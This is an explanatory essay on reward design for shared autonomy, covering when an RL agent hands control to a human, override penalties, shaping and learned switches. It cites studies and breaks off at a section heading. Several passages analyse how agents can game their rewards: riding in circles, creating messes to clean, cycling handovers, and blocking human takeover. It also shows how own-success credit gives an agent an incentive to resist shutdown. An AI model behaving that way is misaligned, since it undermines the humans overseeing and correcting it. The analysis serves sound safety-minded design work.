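# Reward designs for handing control from a reinforcement-learning agent to a more capable human

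## When a human should take over, and what the reward must credit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. Reward is a number the designer assigns to events, such as a positive number for reaching a goal and a negative one for a crash. Many agents share their task with a person. A drone may hold itself level while its operator picks the landing spot, and a car may steer itself until the driver takes the wheel. The agent should hand over control when the person would do better.

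Getting an agent to hand control to a human is a problem of reward design. An agent ordinarily collects reward by acting, but after a handover, the human acts instead. Whether the agent learns to hand over therefore depends heavily on the reward it receives afterward, which designers can easily leave unspecified.

### A shared landing

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) opens with the task of landing a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The person finds it hard to steer because it is unfamiliar and can move in many ways. The robot can fly, but it has trouble telling a good landing site from a bad one, especially if the person has a later task in mind. Researchers call it *shared autonomy* when a human and an agent both contribute to controlling one system.

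Reddy and his co-authors did part of their testing on Lunar Lander, a simple video game. The *state* describes the situation at one moment. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for a software version of the game, gives the state as eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of turning, and one for each leg to show whether it touches the ground. The player has four *actions*: fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. After every step the game gives a *reward*, which is higher when the craft is close to the pad and slow, and lower when it tilts or burns its engines. A safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100. The episode ends when the craft crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest.

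A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Both the agent and the human have one. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total future reward to expect from there if that policy does the flying:

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here E stands for the expected (average) amount, R₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent that knows Q for the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest Q.

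The discount factor can determine whether the agent or the human should fly. Suppose the agent lands safely 70% of the time and needs 50 steps, while the human lands safely 90% of the time but needs 80. A safe landing earns a reward of 100, and all other rewards are zero. With γ = 0.99, the agent's value is about 42 and the human's is about 40, so the slower human scores lower despite landing safely more often. With γ = 1, the values are 70 and 90. The examples from here on use γ = 1 unless otherwise stated.

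### The handover rule

Write Vᴬ(s) for the value if the agent flies on from state s and Vᴴ(s) for the value if the human does. The *competence gap* is Vᴴ(s) − Vᴬ(s). The *switching cost*, c, is what the handover itself costs in time, attention or risk. Control should pass to the human when

Vᴴ(s) − Vᴬ(s) > c.

If success is worth 100 and failure is worth nothing, an agent that succeeds with probability 0.7 has an expected reward of 70, and a human who succeeds with probability 0.9 has an expected reward of 90. The gap is 20, so a handover with a penalty of 5 raises the team's expected reward by 15.

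The rule compares the agent with the human, so an agent in deep difficulty should still keep control if the human would do no better. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) supports this with a simulated quadrotor descending to a target altitude. It reports the total cost of four arrangements, where lower is better. The agent alone incurred 45.6 and the simulated human alone 43.2. A policy that compared expected future costs, including the cost of switching, incurred 40.5. Calling in the human whenever the craft was too far from its target incurred 55.3, which is worse than never switching. The best policy improved on the human alone by only about 6% (the paper's conclusion gives much larger gains, which its own table contradicts), and the "human" was a control formula with a hand-written attention profile. The experiment is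 therefore better evidence against switching on error alone than for the size of the benefit.

In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, if the agent has not asked for a handover, the human's attempt to take over succeeds only with some probability p, but the human incurs the cost c either way. The attempt is therefore worth making only if the gap exceeds c/p. With a gap of 20 and a cost of 5, p has to be above 0.25. A handover that both sides agree on always goes through, which makes a cooperative agent useful, though the agent's side may add a cost of its own.

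The single number c combines several costs. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) separates three: the cost of what happens in the task, the cost of having a given party in control, and the cost of each change of control. Changes of control have their own cost because each one adds to the person's mental load. If two patterns of control have equal results and equal human flying time, the one with fewer switches is therefore better. The cost of having a given party in control can matter just as much. In the landing example, if the human's attention costs 1 per step, the net gain of 15 is gone after fifteen steps.

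The reward must also account for the harm done by waiting for a human. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, learned this from Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that arranged meetings for their research group. An early version learned when to leave a decision to its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. When the limit ran out, one assistant mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The researchers then scored each decision by its expected quality minus a penalty for the delay, and had the assistants plan whole sequences in advance, such as "ask the human, wait five minutes, then decide". Delay matters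 even more with a falling lander, because even a pilot who normally succeeds 90% of the time will always fail if they respond too late.

### What the agent earns after letting go

The designer can use all of this to work out when a handover is good for the team, but the agent learns from its own reward, which may not match the benefit to the team.

Suppose the agent earns 100 when it lands the craft itself and nothing for anything the human does. Keeping control is then worth 70 and letting go is worth 0, so the agent would keep control even if the human never failed. Now suppose the agent earns 100 whenever the craft lands safely, whoever is flying, minus the penalty of 5 for a handover. Keeping control is still worth 70, but letting go is worth 90 − 5 = 85, so the best policy is now to hand over, even though the pilots and the task are the same.

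Under own-success credit, the agent's expected reward doesn't depend on the human's ability, which is a deeper problem than stubbornness. If we restore the game's penalty of 100 for a crash and the agent's chance of landing falls to 0.4, its expected reward for flying on is 40 − 60 = −20. Handing over earns 0, so the agent will hand over to anybody, even a passenger who is certain to crash. When its own chance of landing is high enough, it will keep control no matter who could take over.

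A designer can end up with this kind of credit without choosing it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes human involvement as a program that sits between the agent and its environment. The program normally passes each state and reward to the agent and sends the agent's action back, but when the human is in control, it passes both to the human and never calls the agent. The agent therefore receives no reward or penalty from the human's part of the task. To give joint credit, the designer has to keep counting rewards toward the agent's return while the human is in control.

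Banik and Hovakimyan avoid the problem by assuming that the human and agent minimise a common cost. Scerri and his co-authors likewise define the agent's goal as the success of the joint activity. This assumption is reasonable for planning, but it rules out wrong credit, so neither work offers evidence on how agents behave when the credit is wrong.

Joint credit also does not correct an agent's bad estimates of its own ability. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time but estimates its chances at 90%, it will keep flying rather than hand control to a human who succeeds 85% of the time.

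### Paying for handovers

A simpler design leaves the credit as it is and gives the agent a flat bonus, b, for every handover. Under joint credit, the agent then hands over whenever the gap exceeds c − b instead of c. With b = 30 and c = 5, it hands over whenever the gap is above −25, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time hands over to any human who succeeds more than 45% of the time.

| What the agent earns | Keeps control | Hands over to a human at 0.9 | Hands over to a human at 0.5 |
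|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for its own success only | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 for joint success, minus 5 per handover | 70 | 85 | 45 |
| The same, plus a bonus of 30 | 70 | 115 | 75 |
| 100 for its own success, plus a bonus of 75 | 70 | 75 | 75 |

With the human at 0.5, the bonus of 30 makes handing over worth 75 to the agent, against 70 for flying on, but handing over lowers the team's expected result from 70 to 45. Any bonus above 25 is enough to make the agent hand over in this case. Under own-success credit, the bonus has to exceed 70 to have any effect, and the agent then hands over to every human, because a flat bonus doesn't depend on the human's skill.

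If the agent can also take control back, even a small bonus for handing over is dangerous. With a bonus of 6, a handover penalty of 5 and no penalty for retaking control, the agent gains 1 each time it gives control away and takes it back, and it can repeat this for as long as time allows. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar problem in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles near the start. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats a textbook case in which a cleaning robot makes more rubbish so that it can earn more reward by collecting it. Similarly, an agent rewarded for handovers could steer into difficulties to create more occasions for them.

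*Reward shaping* is the general name for adding terms to a task's reward in order to steer what the agent learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and pays the agent, for each move from state s to state s′, the extra amount

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

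The agent gains on the way up to a state of high potential and pays the gain back on the way down, so going in circles earns nothing. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, sets out the proof in a few lines. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the best Q-values, rearrange, and the result is the same equation for the shaped task, with

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The amount subtracted is the same for every action in a given state, so the ranking of the actions and the best policy don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

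For handovers, the state can include who has control, with a potential of 10 for every state in which the human has control and 0 for every other state, including the end of the episode. Handing over then adds 10 to the reward, while taking control back or reaching the end with the human still in control subtracts 10. These changes cancel, so an agent that faced 70 against 85, or 70 against 0, still faces the same values.

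For undiscounted tasks, Klassen's statement of the theorem requires the potential to be 0 at the final state. If the designer ends the agent's episode at handover and leaves the potential there at 10, the agent keeps the 10, and shaping that was meant to be harmless becomes a flat bonus.

So potential-based shaping cannot create a reason to defer. It can only help an agent find one that is already in the reward. That help may be large, as Ng, Harada and Russell report substantial reductions in learning time. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values already include the potential. A designer can therefore use shaping to give the agent an initial guess, such as that handing over is good near the ground in a crosswind. Experience will confirm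 or correct that guess under joint credit, but will gradually erase it under own-success credit.

### Three meanings of "gradual"

The handovers so far have been all or nothing. Handing over control gradually can mean any of three things, and what the reward must credit differs among them.

One is *blending*, in which both parties steer at every moment and the system combines their commands, for instance as a weighted average. In a related method from Reddy and his co-authors, the agent sees the human's command, discards every action whose Q-value is too low, and executes the remaining action closest to that command. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much imperfection the agent tolerates in the human's commands. Since the agent never fully hands over control and the task reward covers the joint result, the question of crediting it for what happens after a handover hardly arises. The agent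 may correct the human too often, and *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes penalties and budgets to limit this. Banik and Hovakimyan object that blending needs the human's input at every step, which is tiring and leaves no attention for anything else.

"Gradual" can also mean that the agent helps less as the person improves. Suppose a trainee pilot's success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over some weeks. With the agent at 0.7 and a handover cost of 5, control should start to pass to the trainee when she reaches 0.75. But she may never reach 0.75 if she never flies, and a reward that counts only today's landing gives the agent no reason to let her practise. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) describes the opposite case, where the human does less as the agent improves. That system assigns one cost to asking the human for a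 demonstration and another to failing, and it becomes increasingly autonomous as it learns from the demonstrations.

The remaining meaning is *movement between fixed levels of autonomy*. A lander might have three: the agent flies alone, the agent flies and the human may veto, or the human flies alone. Each change of level is an ordinary handover of some part of the control, with its own gap and cost. Designers can also set the overall level of autonomy by adjusting the cost assigned to human control. In the scheme of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, a higher cost makes the system more automated.

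### Shutdown

A handover can last for one action, for part of the task or for good. *Shutdown* is a permanent handover, after which the agent does not act again. The rule for when it should happen is the same as before, but the agent can lose much more reward. Suppose the craft makes an endless series of landings, each counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent with a 0.7 chance of success that earns only by its own success gives up 70 if it lets the human fly once. If it lets itself be shut down, it gives up 70/(1 − 0.9) = 700, so its incentive to avoid shutdown is ten times as strong. With joint credit, it gets 700 for staying on and 900 − 5 = 895 for shutdown. Joint credit is harder to arrange here, though. If shutdown also stops the agent's learning, no later reward can reach it, so the designer has to credit the human's expected results at the moment of shutdown.

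A flat bonus works no better here than it did for a single landing. Below 700, the own-success agent still has an incentive to resist shutdown, and above 700 it has an incentive to cause it. Either incentive conflicts with being *corrigible*, which means accepting correction or shutdown without trying to prevent or cause it.

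## Charging the agent each time it overrides the human

A handover can be as short as a single action. In the designs described here, the human is in control by default. At every step the human picks an action, and the agent either lets it stand (a deferral) or replaces it (an *agent override*). Lunar Lander runs at 50 steps a second, so the agent makes this choice thousands of times in a few minutes. The agent should leave the human's action alone when it is good enough, and the designer has to decide what "good enough" means.

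### A tolerance for imperfect commands

Reddy and colleagues put the restraint outside the reward. Their agent learns Q-values from the task's reward, and a separate rule then discards the low-value actions and picks the remaining one closest to the human's command. Call the action with the highest Q-value a\* and the human's action aᴴ. The rule measures how far each action stands above the worst one available,

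D(a) = Q(s, a) − (lowest Q-value in state s),

and allows every action for which

D(a) ≥ (1 − α) D(a\*).

The agent accepts only the best action when the tolerance α is 0, and any action the human takes when α is 1. If the worst action is worth 20, the best 100 and the human's 60, the human's action is halfway between the worst and the best, so the agent accepts it when α is 0.6 but overrides it when α is 0.4.

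This threshold depends on the gap between the best and worst actions in each state, so the agent can override the human to avoid a small loss yet accept a much larger one elsewhere. With α = 0.6, if the worst action is worth 50, the best 51 and the human's 50.2, the agent overrides the human to gain 0.8. If the worst is worth 0, the best 100 and the human's 45, the agent lets the human's action stand, at a loss of 55. Reddy and his co-authors chose the rule because it gives the same answer when a designer rescales all the Q-values, but this also means it ignores the absolute size of a loss.

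They had two reasons for making the agent follow the human at all. People steer by watching what their commands do, so they steer worse when the agent keeps ignoring those commands. The human may also know something the agent doesn't. In their version of Lunar Lander, the landing site moved between episodes, and only the human could see the flags that marked it.

Twelve people played 30 episodes alone and 30 with the agent, with α at 0.6. All of them landed more often and crashed less often with the agent than alone. The teams also landed more often than the agent alone, but crashed more often. Four other people flew a real quadrotor, which had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at an object that only the person knew. Here Reddy and colleagues set α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so releasing the keys gave the agent control. The participants turned the camera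 towards the object and then let the agent fly to the pad. With only four people, this is anecdotal evidence, but it is a good example of the person and the agent each doing the part they were better at.

The Q-values in this method can overestimate the value of deferring to the human. The learning update assumes that the agent will pick the best action at every later step, but in practice the agent will often let the human's action stand. The agent therefore values a poor command as one mistake followed by excellent flying, when the human may well keep making mistakes.

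### Putting the charge in the reward

Weihao Tan and colleagues, in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, use the reward to restrain the agent from overriding the human. The agent sees the state and the human's chosen action, and treats the human as part of the environment. It gets joint credit, meaning it collects the task's reward at every step, including those when it lets the human fly. The designer then penalizes overriding in one of three ways.

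**A fixed penalty.** The agent pays λ for every override:

reward = R(s, a, s′) − λI,

where I is 1 if the agent's action differs from the human's and 0 if it is the same.

The agent has a budget of b overrides per episode, and the number left is part of the state it sees. Each override lowers b by one. At b = 0, the system executes the human's action whatever the agent chooses, and trying to override reduces the agent's reward by λ.

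**An adaptive penalty.** The designer sets a target override rate, c′, and the learning process finds the λ that produces it. Formally, the agent maximises the expected task reward subject to a limit on the expected number of overrides. After each step the penalty changes by

λ ← λ − η(c′ − I),

where η is a small step size. With c′ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, each override raises λ by 0.009 and each deferral lowers it by 0.001. The two balance when the agent overrides one action in ten. A user can choose such a target without knowing anything about the scale of the rewards.

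All three apply only to the agent's overrides. The agent could avoid a charge for human takeovers by keeping the human from taking over.

### The threshold

A fixed penalty makes the agent override only when

Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, aᴴ) > λ.

Suppose a safe landing earns a reward of 100 and any other outcome earns 0. The craft lands safely with probability 0.60 if the agent leaves the human's action alone and 0.75 if the agent corrects it, so overriding raises the expected reward by 15. If the charge for each override is λ = 10, the agent gains 5 by overriding and does so. If λ = 20, it would lose 5, so it lets the human's action stand. The agent needs to know the value of this command in this state, but doesn't need a separate estimate of how good the human is overall.

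The Q-values in the formula include any future penalties. If it takes ten overrides in a row to bring the craft back under control, a penalty of 2 per override adds up to 20, so the agent will not begin a rescue worth 15. Conversely, if the penalty is 10, the agent will still make an override that gains only 5 when doing so avoids two more overrides later.

Discounting further increases the benefit needed to justify an override, since the penalty is immediate and the benefit comes later. Tan and colleagues argue against discounting in their formulation, but their listed training settings include a discount factor of 0.99 for Lunar Lander and 0.9 for Super Mario. At 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives thirty steps later counts for about 0.4, so even a penalty of 0.5 would stop the agent from overriding the human to secure it.

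They demonstrate the threshold in a small grid, where a simulated player walks towards a goal worth 10, past water worth −10, and sometimes slips sideways. With a penalty of 3, the highest they tried, the agent overrides only when the player is about to step into the water. As the penalty falls towards 0, the agent overrides at more squares, and eventually does so to put the player on a better route.

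The threshold also permits losses. At λ = 20, the agent lets through any command that lowers the chance of landing by less than 20 percentage points. The limit applies to each command separately, so three mistakes of 15 points each can lower the chance by 45 points. The flat bonus for handovers had the same defect. Tan and his co-authors deliberately accept the loss to leave people in charge of their own game or wheelchair, but λ then has to represent how much being in charge is worth to the user, in units of task reward. If a designer multiplies the task's rewards by ten and forgets to change λ, the agent will interfere over losses one-tenth as large.

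Penalising overrides is still safer than rewarding deferrals. The two lead to the same behaviour when episodes have a fixed length, but Lunar Lander episodes vary in length, up to 1,000 steps. If each deferral earned a reward of 1, an agent that always deferred to a human who hovered harmlessly until time ran out would collect 1,000, ten times the reward for a safe landing. With a penalty of 1 per override instead, the same hovering would add nothing to the agent's reward.

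When the agent has a limited budget of overrides, the threshold for using one changes during the episode. The agent should override only if the gain now exceeds the expected gain from saving the override for later. Suppose it has one left and there is a 40% chance of an emergency in which overriding would be worth 50 points. Saving the override is worth 20 points in expectation, so the agent should let a 15-point slip pass. Close to the ground, when little can still go wrong, it should correct the same slip.

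### What the experiments found

Tan and colleagues tested all three designs on Lunar Lander with four simulated pilots:

- one that did nothing
- a trained expert that repeated its previous action 80% of the time
- the same expert with a random action 25% of the time
- one that only fired its side engines towards the pad

They also used the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, with an expert player that sometimes acted at random. For every setting of each design, they trained ten agents from different random seeds and tested each agent for 100 episodes. They compared the results with those of the tolerance rule from Reddy and his co-authors.

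The fixed penalty did best. In almost every case it reached a given return with fewer overrides than the tolerance rule, and on Mario it came close to the best possible return while overriding only 21% of actions. Its overrides with the side-engine pilot also came in sensible places, clustering where the craft was falling fast or tilting steeply. The tolerance rule made some unnecessary overrides above the pad, where the pilot was rightly doing nothing, as one would expect from a rule that ignores how little is at stake.

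The budget did about as well as the tolerance rule with three of the pilots but very badly with the one that kept repeating its actions. That pilot takes far more steps to finish an episode, so the same number of overrides covers a much smaller share of its flight.

With the adaptive penalty, the agent earned high returns but overrode the pilot often, almost regardless of the target. Even with a target of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, the team scored far above the pilot alone, but the agent did not keep to the target. Tan and colleagues concede that the method can't serve a user who wants very few overrides. They explain that the limit is soft, so the agent still overrides whenever the gain exceeds the current penalty. With a target of 0, the update can only raise λ, so the overrides should stop given enough training. Presumably λ had not risen far enough when training ended.

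They also say the method encourages overrides when the rate is below target. Their formula requires λ to be at least 0, so the charge can drop to zero but can't become a reward. However, their printed algorithm has no step that keeps λ from falling below 0. If λ became negative, the agent would be rewarded for overriding the human.

All of these pilots were simulated. An expert that occasionally slips is about the easiest partner to correct, because the agent needs to override it only roughly as often as it makes a harmful slip, and everything else it does is already right. The researchers count overrides as a stand-in for the user's satisfaction, but simulated pilots have no satisfaction to measure. People who flew with the earlier agent liked how it prevented crashes, but found it somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft.

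It's also unclear whether users should set the level of help themselves. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes an assistant that gives more help near obstacles and less in open space or when the user's goal is unclear. Participants finished 26% faster with it than when they adjusted the level by hand. But they had the help switched on, so the result doesn't show what they could do without it.

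### Withdrawing help as the person learns

An agent trained to help one pilot may not help another well. When Reddy and colleagues trained and tested an agent with the side-engine pilot, the team landed 46% of the time, compared with 10% when the agent had been trained with the randomly erring expert. The flying of a person who is still learning changes so much that every few weeks the agent is in effect helping a different pilot.

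A fixed penalty handles part of this. As the person improves, fewer of their commands lose more than λ, so the agent overrides them less often without anyone changing a setting. But the overrides may also prevent the person from improving. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, point out that a student who gives a wrong command and then sees a good result, because the agent silently corrected it, may credit the result to the command.

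*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports evidence from simulations that this matters. In a multi-armed bandit, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and tries to find the best one. Across 100,000 runs for each kind of simulated player, a robot that ignored that the player was still learning did worse than no robot in almost every case. Accounting for learning usually helped even when the robot had the wrong model of how the player learned, although some wrong models did harm.

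With the adaptive penalty, a designer can gradually withdraw the agent's help by lowering the target over time. Suppose the agent is overriding 20% of commands, as intended, and the designer cuts the target to 10%. With η = 0.01, λ then rises by an average of 0.01 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.001 per step, or about 1 every thousand steps. The agent drops its least valuable corrections first and keeps the ones that prevent crashes, much as a good instructor would. But the schedule ends at low targets, where the adaptive method failed in the experiments. A shrinking budget would be more dependable there, because a budget of 0 allows no overrides. Tan and his co-authors mention training as a use for their methods, but they did not test a falling target or budget.

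In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Bragg and Brunskill (2020) argue that an assistant should often help in a way that also lets the person learn or keep a skill. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, works like the bumpers in a bowling alley's gutters. According to Srivastava and her colleagues, the agent considers overriding only when the gap between the best action and the student's exceeds a threshold, and then overrides with a probability proportional to the gap. If the probability is the gap divided by 100, the agent corrects a 20-point mistake one time in five and an 80-point mistake four times in five. Students therefore see the consequences of their small mistakes, while the agent prevents most of the large ones. Bragg and Brunskill report that students learned much better while still receiving a high level of support in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task. The method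 makes the strong assumption that a student, such as a trainee pilot, learns the way a Q-learning program does.

Srivastava and colleagues drop that assumption. They estimate how much a student could learn from a state by comparing the expected reward there with and without help:

φ(s) = E[reward with help] − E[reward without help],

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the student has mastered a state, help adds little. If the state is hopeless, a little help doesn't rescue it. In between, φ is high. The agent steers towards states with high φ, and once there it cuts its own share of the control from w to w(1 − φ), so that the student does the work. The reasoning depends on the help being mild. A strong enough agent would rescue the student from anything, and φ would then be highest in the most hopeless states. In the Lunar Lander tests the agent's basic share was only 0.1.

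After 300 practice episodes, simulated students trained this way flew better unaided than students trained with the Bumpers algorithm, with the tolerance rule or with no help. With help, they scored about as well as students trained with Bumpers or the tolerance rule. In two driving tasks with 60 people, the researchers report gains in unaided skill up to seven times those from ordinary blended control, and half as many collisions as in practice without help. The sevenfold figure is the best case, and such a ratio can be large because the gain from blending was small. Still, the method improved real people's unaided skill more than blending did, and unaided skill is what matters for a later handover.

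### Better now or better in a month

The most direct test of fading help comes from outside reinforcement learning. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, taught CPR chest compressions with a headset that showed trainees their depth and rhythm and a mannequin whose chest pushed back to correct them. Twelve people had full help in all three rounds of training. Another twelve had full help in the first round, weaker help that appeared only after clear errors in the second, and little more than brief warnings in the third. This schedule was fixed in advance, and the study involved no reward-trained agent. Both groups then took a test without help, and again 30 days later.

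| Accuracy without help | Just after training | 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, full help throughout | 0.818 | 0.730 |
| Depth, fading help | 0.785 | 0.748 |
| Rate, full help throughout | 0.851 | 0.779 |
| Rate, fading help | 0.826 | 0.797 |

Fading help gave lower scores at first and higher scores a month later. The later advantage was less than two percentage points, in small groups of mostly medical students, so its size deserves little weight. The reversal is more interesting, and it was statistically significant for both measures. Over the month, depth accuracy fell by 0.037 in the fading group and by 0.088 in the other group.

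The timing of the reward would determine which schedule an agent learned. An agent rewarded with the trainee's score on the first test would learn to keep helping, while one rewarded with the score after 30 days would learn to withdraw. Dong and colleagues make a similar distinction between training and real emergencies, where they think continuous help is probably right because the patient needs good compressions now.

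Skills also fade when people already have them. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. He also cites research on airline pilots, whose manual flying depended much more on how recently they had flown by hand than on their total experience. His own contribution is a mathematical model of how reliance on a tool erodes competence. If x is the share of the steps that the tool performs and k is the person's competence, then

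rate of change of k = r(1 − x)(m − k) − μxk,

where r is the speed of learning, μ the speed of decay and m the highest competence the person can reach with that tool. If x stays constant, k settles where the two terms cancel. With r = μ and m = 1, that is at k = 1 − x, so a person whose tool performs 80% of the steps ends up at a fifth of full competence.

In the full model, x is not constant, because people rely on the tool more as their competence falls, and that reliance lowers their competence further. Past a certain level of availability, competence collapses, and it recovers only when the tool becomes much scarcer than it was when the collapse began. Krakauer rates the evidence for this trap as moderate and indirect, and the exact tipping points depend on parameters he chose. The evidence that unused skills decay is much stronger.

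A fixed override penalty can produce the same loop even if the person never chooses to rely on the agent. As a pilot gets rusty, more of their commands lose more reward than the penalty λ, so the agent overrides more often and the pilot gets less practice. A budget breaks the loop by capping overrides however badly the pilot flies. However, this lets more bad commands through, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so in an aircraft.

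The damage shows up at the next full handover. In the earlier example, the human lands 90% of the time, the agent lands 70% of the time, and the handover cost is 5. If months of overrides bring the human down to 74%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, which is less than the handover cost, so the rule that favoured the human now favours keeping the agent in control. That would be the right choice on that day, but the human would keep losing practice. The agent in Tan et al.'s design has no incentive to prevent this, because its reward stops at the end of the episode and doesn't include the human's later flights.

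## Switching control to whoever is expected to do better

An agent that can override single actions observes a human command at every step and can compare it with its own. A *learned switch* instead assigns whole stretches of the task to the human or the agent, and it observes what the human does only while the human has control. The handover rule compares Vᴴ with Vᴬ as if both were known, but a learned switch has to estimate them from experience that depends on who it puts in control.

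### Two layers of decision

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues divide every time step into two layers. In the upper layer, a switch picks who acts now, based on the current state and who had control in the previous step. In the lower layer, that party chooses an action by its own policy, and the environment moves to the next state. The switch cannot choose the action itself, so if the agent is about to make a bad turn, the switch can only hand control to the human.

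The switch tries to minimise the expected total cost of an episode,

total cost = sum over all steps t of [c′(sₜ, aₜ) + c_c(dₜ) + c_x(dₜ, dₜ₋₁)],

where dₜ is the party in control at step t, and c′, c_c and c_x are the three costs from before: for the task, for having that party in control and for a change of control.

Suppose the agent incurs a task penalty of 3 per step on a difficult stretch of road and the human incurs 1. Human control adds a penalty of 0.5 per step, and every change of control adds 4. Giving the human control reduces the total by 1.5 per step, but the two changes, to the human and back, add 8. The switching policy should therefore give the human control for stretches of six steps or more and leave shorter ones to the agent.

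The switch has joint credit, since c′ counts in full whoever is driving. The agent earns nothing from the human's driving, but this does no harm because the agent doesn't decide when to hand over control. The designer has given that decision to the switch, which gains nothing from keeping the agent in control.

### How an early underestimate becomes permanent

In the lander example, suppose the agent lands 70% of the time, the human lands 90% of the time, and each handover carries a penalty of 5. The switch is given the agent's rate but not the human's, so it estimates the human's from two trial flights. The chance of at least one crash in two flights is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the human crashes once, the switch estimates the human's value at 50, or 45 after the penalty, which is below the agent's 70. A switch that always follows its best estimate then leaves the agent in control. The human never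 flies again, so the estimate stays at 50, and the team scores an average of 15 points less per flight than it would with the human in control.

The opposite error corrects itself. A switch that overrates the human will call the human, record the crashes and lower its estimate.

The usual remedy is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means judging each option by the best value that the evidence still allows. Suppose the switch adds a margin of 60/√n points to its estimate after n human flights. After two flights with one crash, the human scores 50 + 42 − 5 = 87, which beats 70, so the human flies again. With more flights, the margin shrinks and the estimate approaches 90, which leaves the human ahead by 15 after the 5-point deduction.

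If the human lands only half the time, the margin shrinks to about 24 after six flights. The human's score is then just under 70, and the switch stops handing over control. Those six flights lose about 25 points each, or 150 in all. Failing to test the good pilot loses the same amount every ten flights.

This simple margin can still fail. If the human crashes on the first two flights, which happens 1% of the time, the score is 0 + 42 − 5 = 37 and the human never gets another chance. The margin must therefore also grow slowly with the total number of flights.

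### Learning the human's policy

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues apply the same idea to the human's policy. Their method counts how often the human has taken each action in each state. If the human had control 20 times in some state and turned left 12 times, the estimated probability of turning left there is 0.6. In a state where the human has never had control, the method starts from equal probabilities for all actions. It also counts what happens in the environment after each action.

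The method puts a margin around both kinds of estimate. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of observations and grows very slowly with the number of episodes. Before each episode, the method works backwards from the last step to find the switching policy with the lowest cost, assuming the drivers and the road are as favourable as the margins allow. It then uses that policy for the episode and adds the new observations to its counts.

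The measure of success is *regret*, the extra cost accumulated compared with the best switching policy for someone who knew everything from the start. Their theorem says that, with high probability, regret stays below a quantity that grows roughly as

L|S|√(|A|T),

where L is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and T the total number of steps so far. If T quadruples, the bound doubles, so the extra cost per step halves. The stuck switch in the lander example has regret that grows in proportion to T, and its loss per flight never falls.

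For a single human and agent, this guarantee is no better than that of UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm that treats the choice of driver as an ordinary action. UCRL2's bound includes the number of drivers, here two, and the new bound replaces it with the number of actions. The new algorithm has an advantage when several teams drive on similar roads, because the teams can share their estimates of the road. With ten teams, the part of the bound that concerns the road grows by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 for separate copies of UCRL2.

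Sharing matters because the margins rule nothing out until there are many observations. With the sizes used in their driving simulation, a thousand episodes and a 5% allowance for error, the margin on the human's policy starts to rule out possibilities only after about 40 observations of the human in the same state. The margin for the road requires about 690 observations of the same action in the same state. It requires more because its formula allows for any of nearly 1,900 next states, while the human has only three actions to choose from.

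The simulation used a three-lane road and episodes of ten steps. The penalty was 2 for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The researchers had trained the machine driver on roads without other cars. The simulated human estimated the penalty for each of the three cells ahead, with some random error, and steered for the one with the lowest estimate. This made the human worse than the machine on empty roads but better in traffic.

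The switch learned to let the machine drive on empty roads and to call the human as traffic increased. It called the human more often in heavy traffic when human control and switching carried no penalty. Over 20,000 episodes with one team, it did about as well as UCRL2, while either driver alone accumulated regret at a constant rate. With ten teams, whose simulated humans differed in skill, it clearly beat UCRL2 within 5,000 episodes, and both results match the theory.

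The method assumes the human's policy never changes, though Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that real people often change how they act when control passes back and forth. The counts also never decay, so a trainee's early mistakes weigh as much as last week's flights. Optimism protects a good pilot from a short run of bad luck, but it helps much less when a pilot was bad for a long time and has since improved.

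### The mirror image: an expert who is too good

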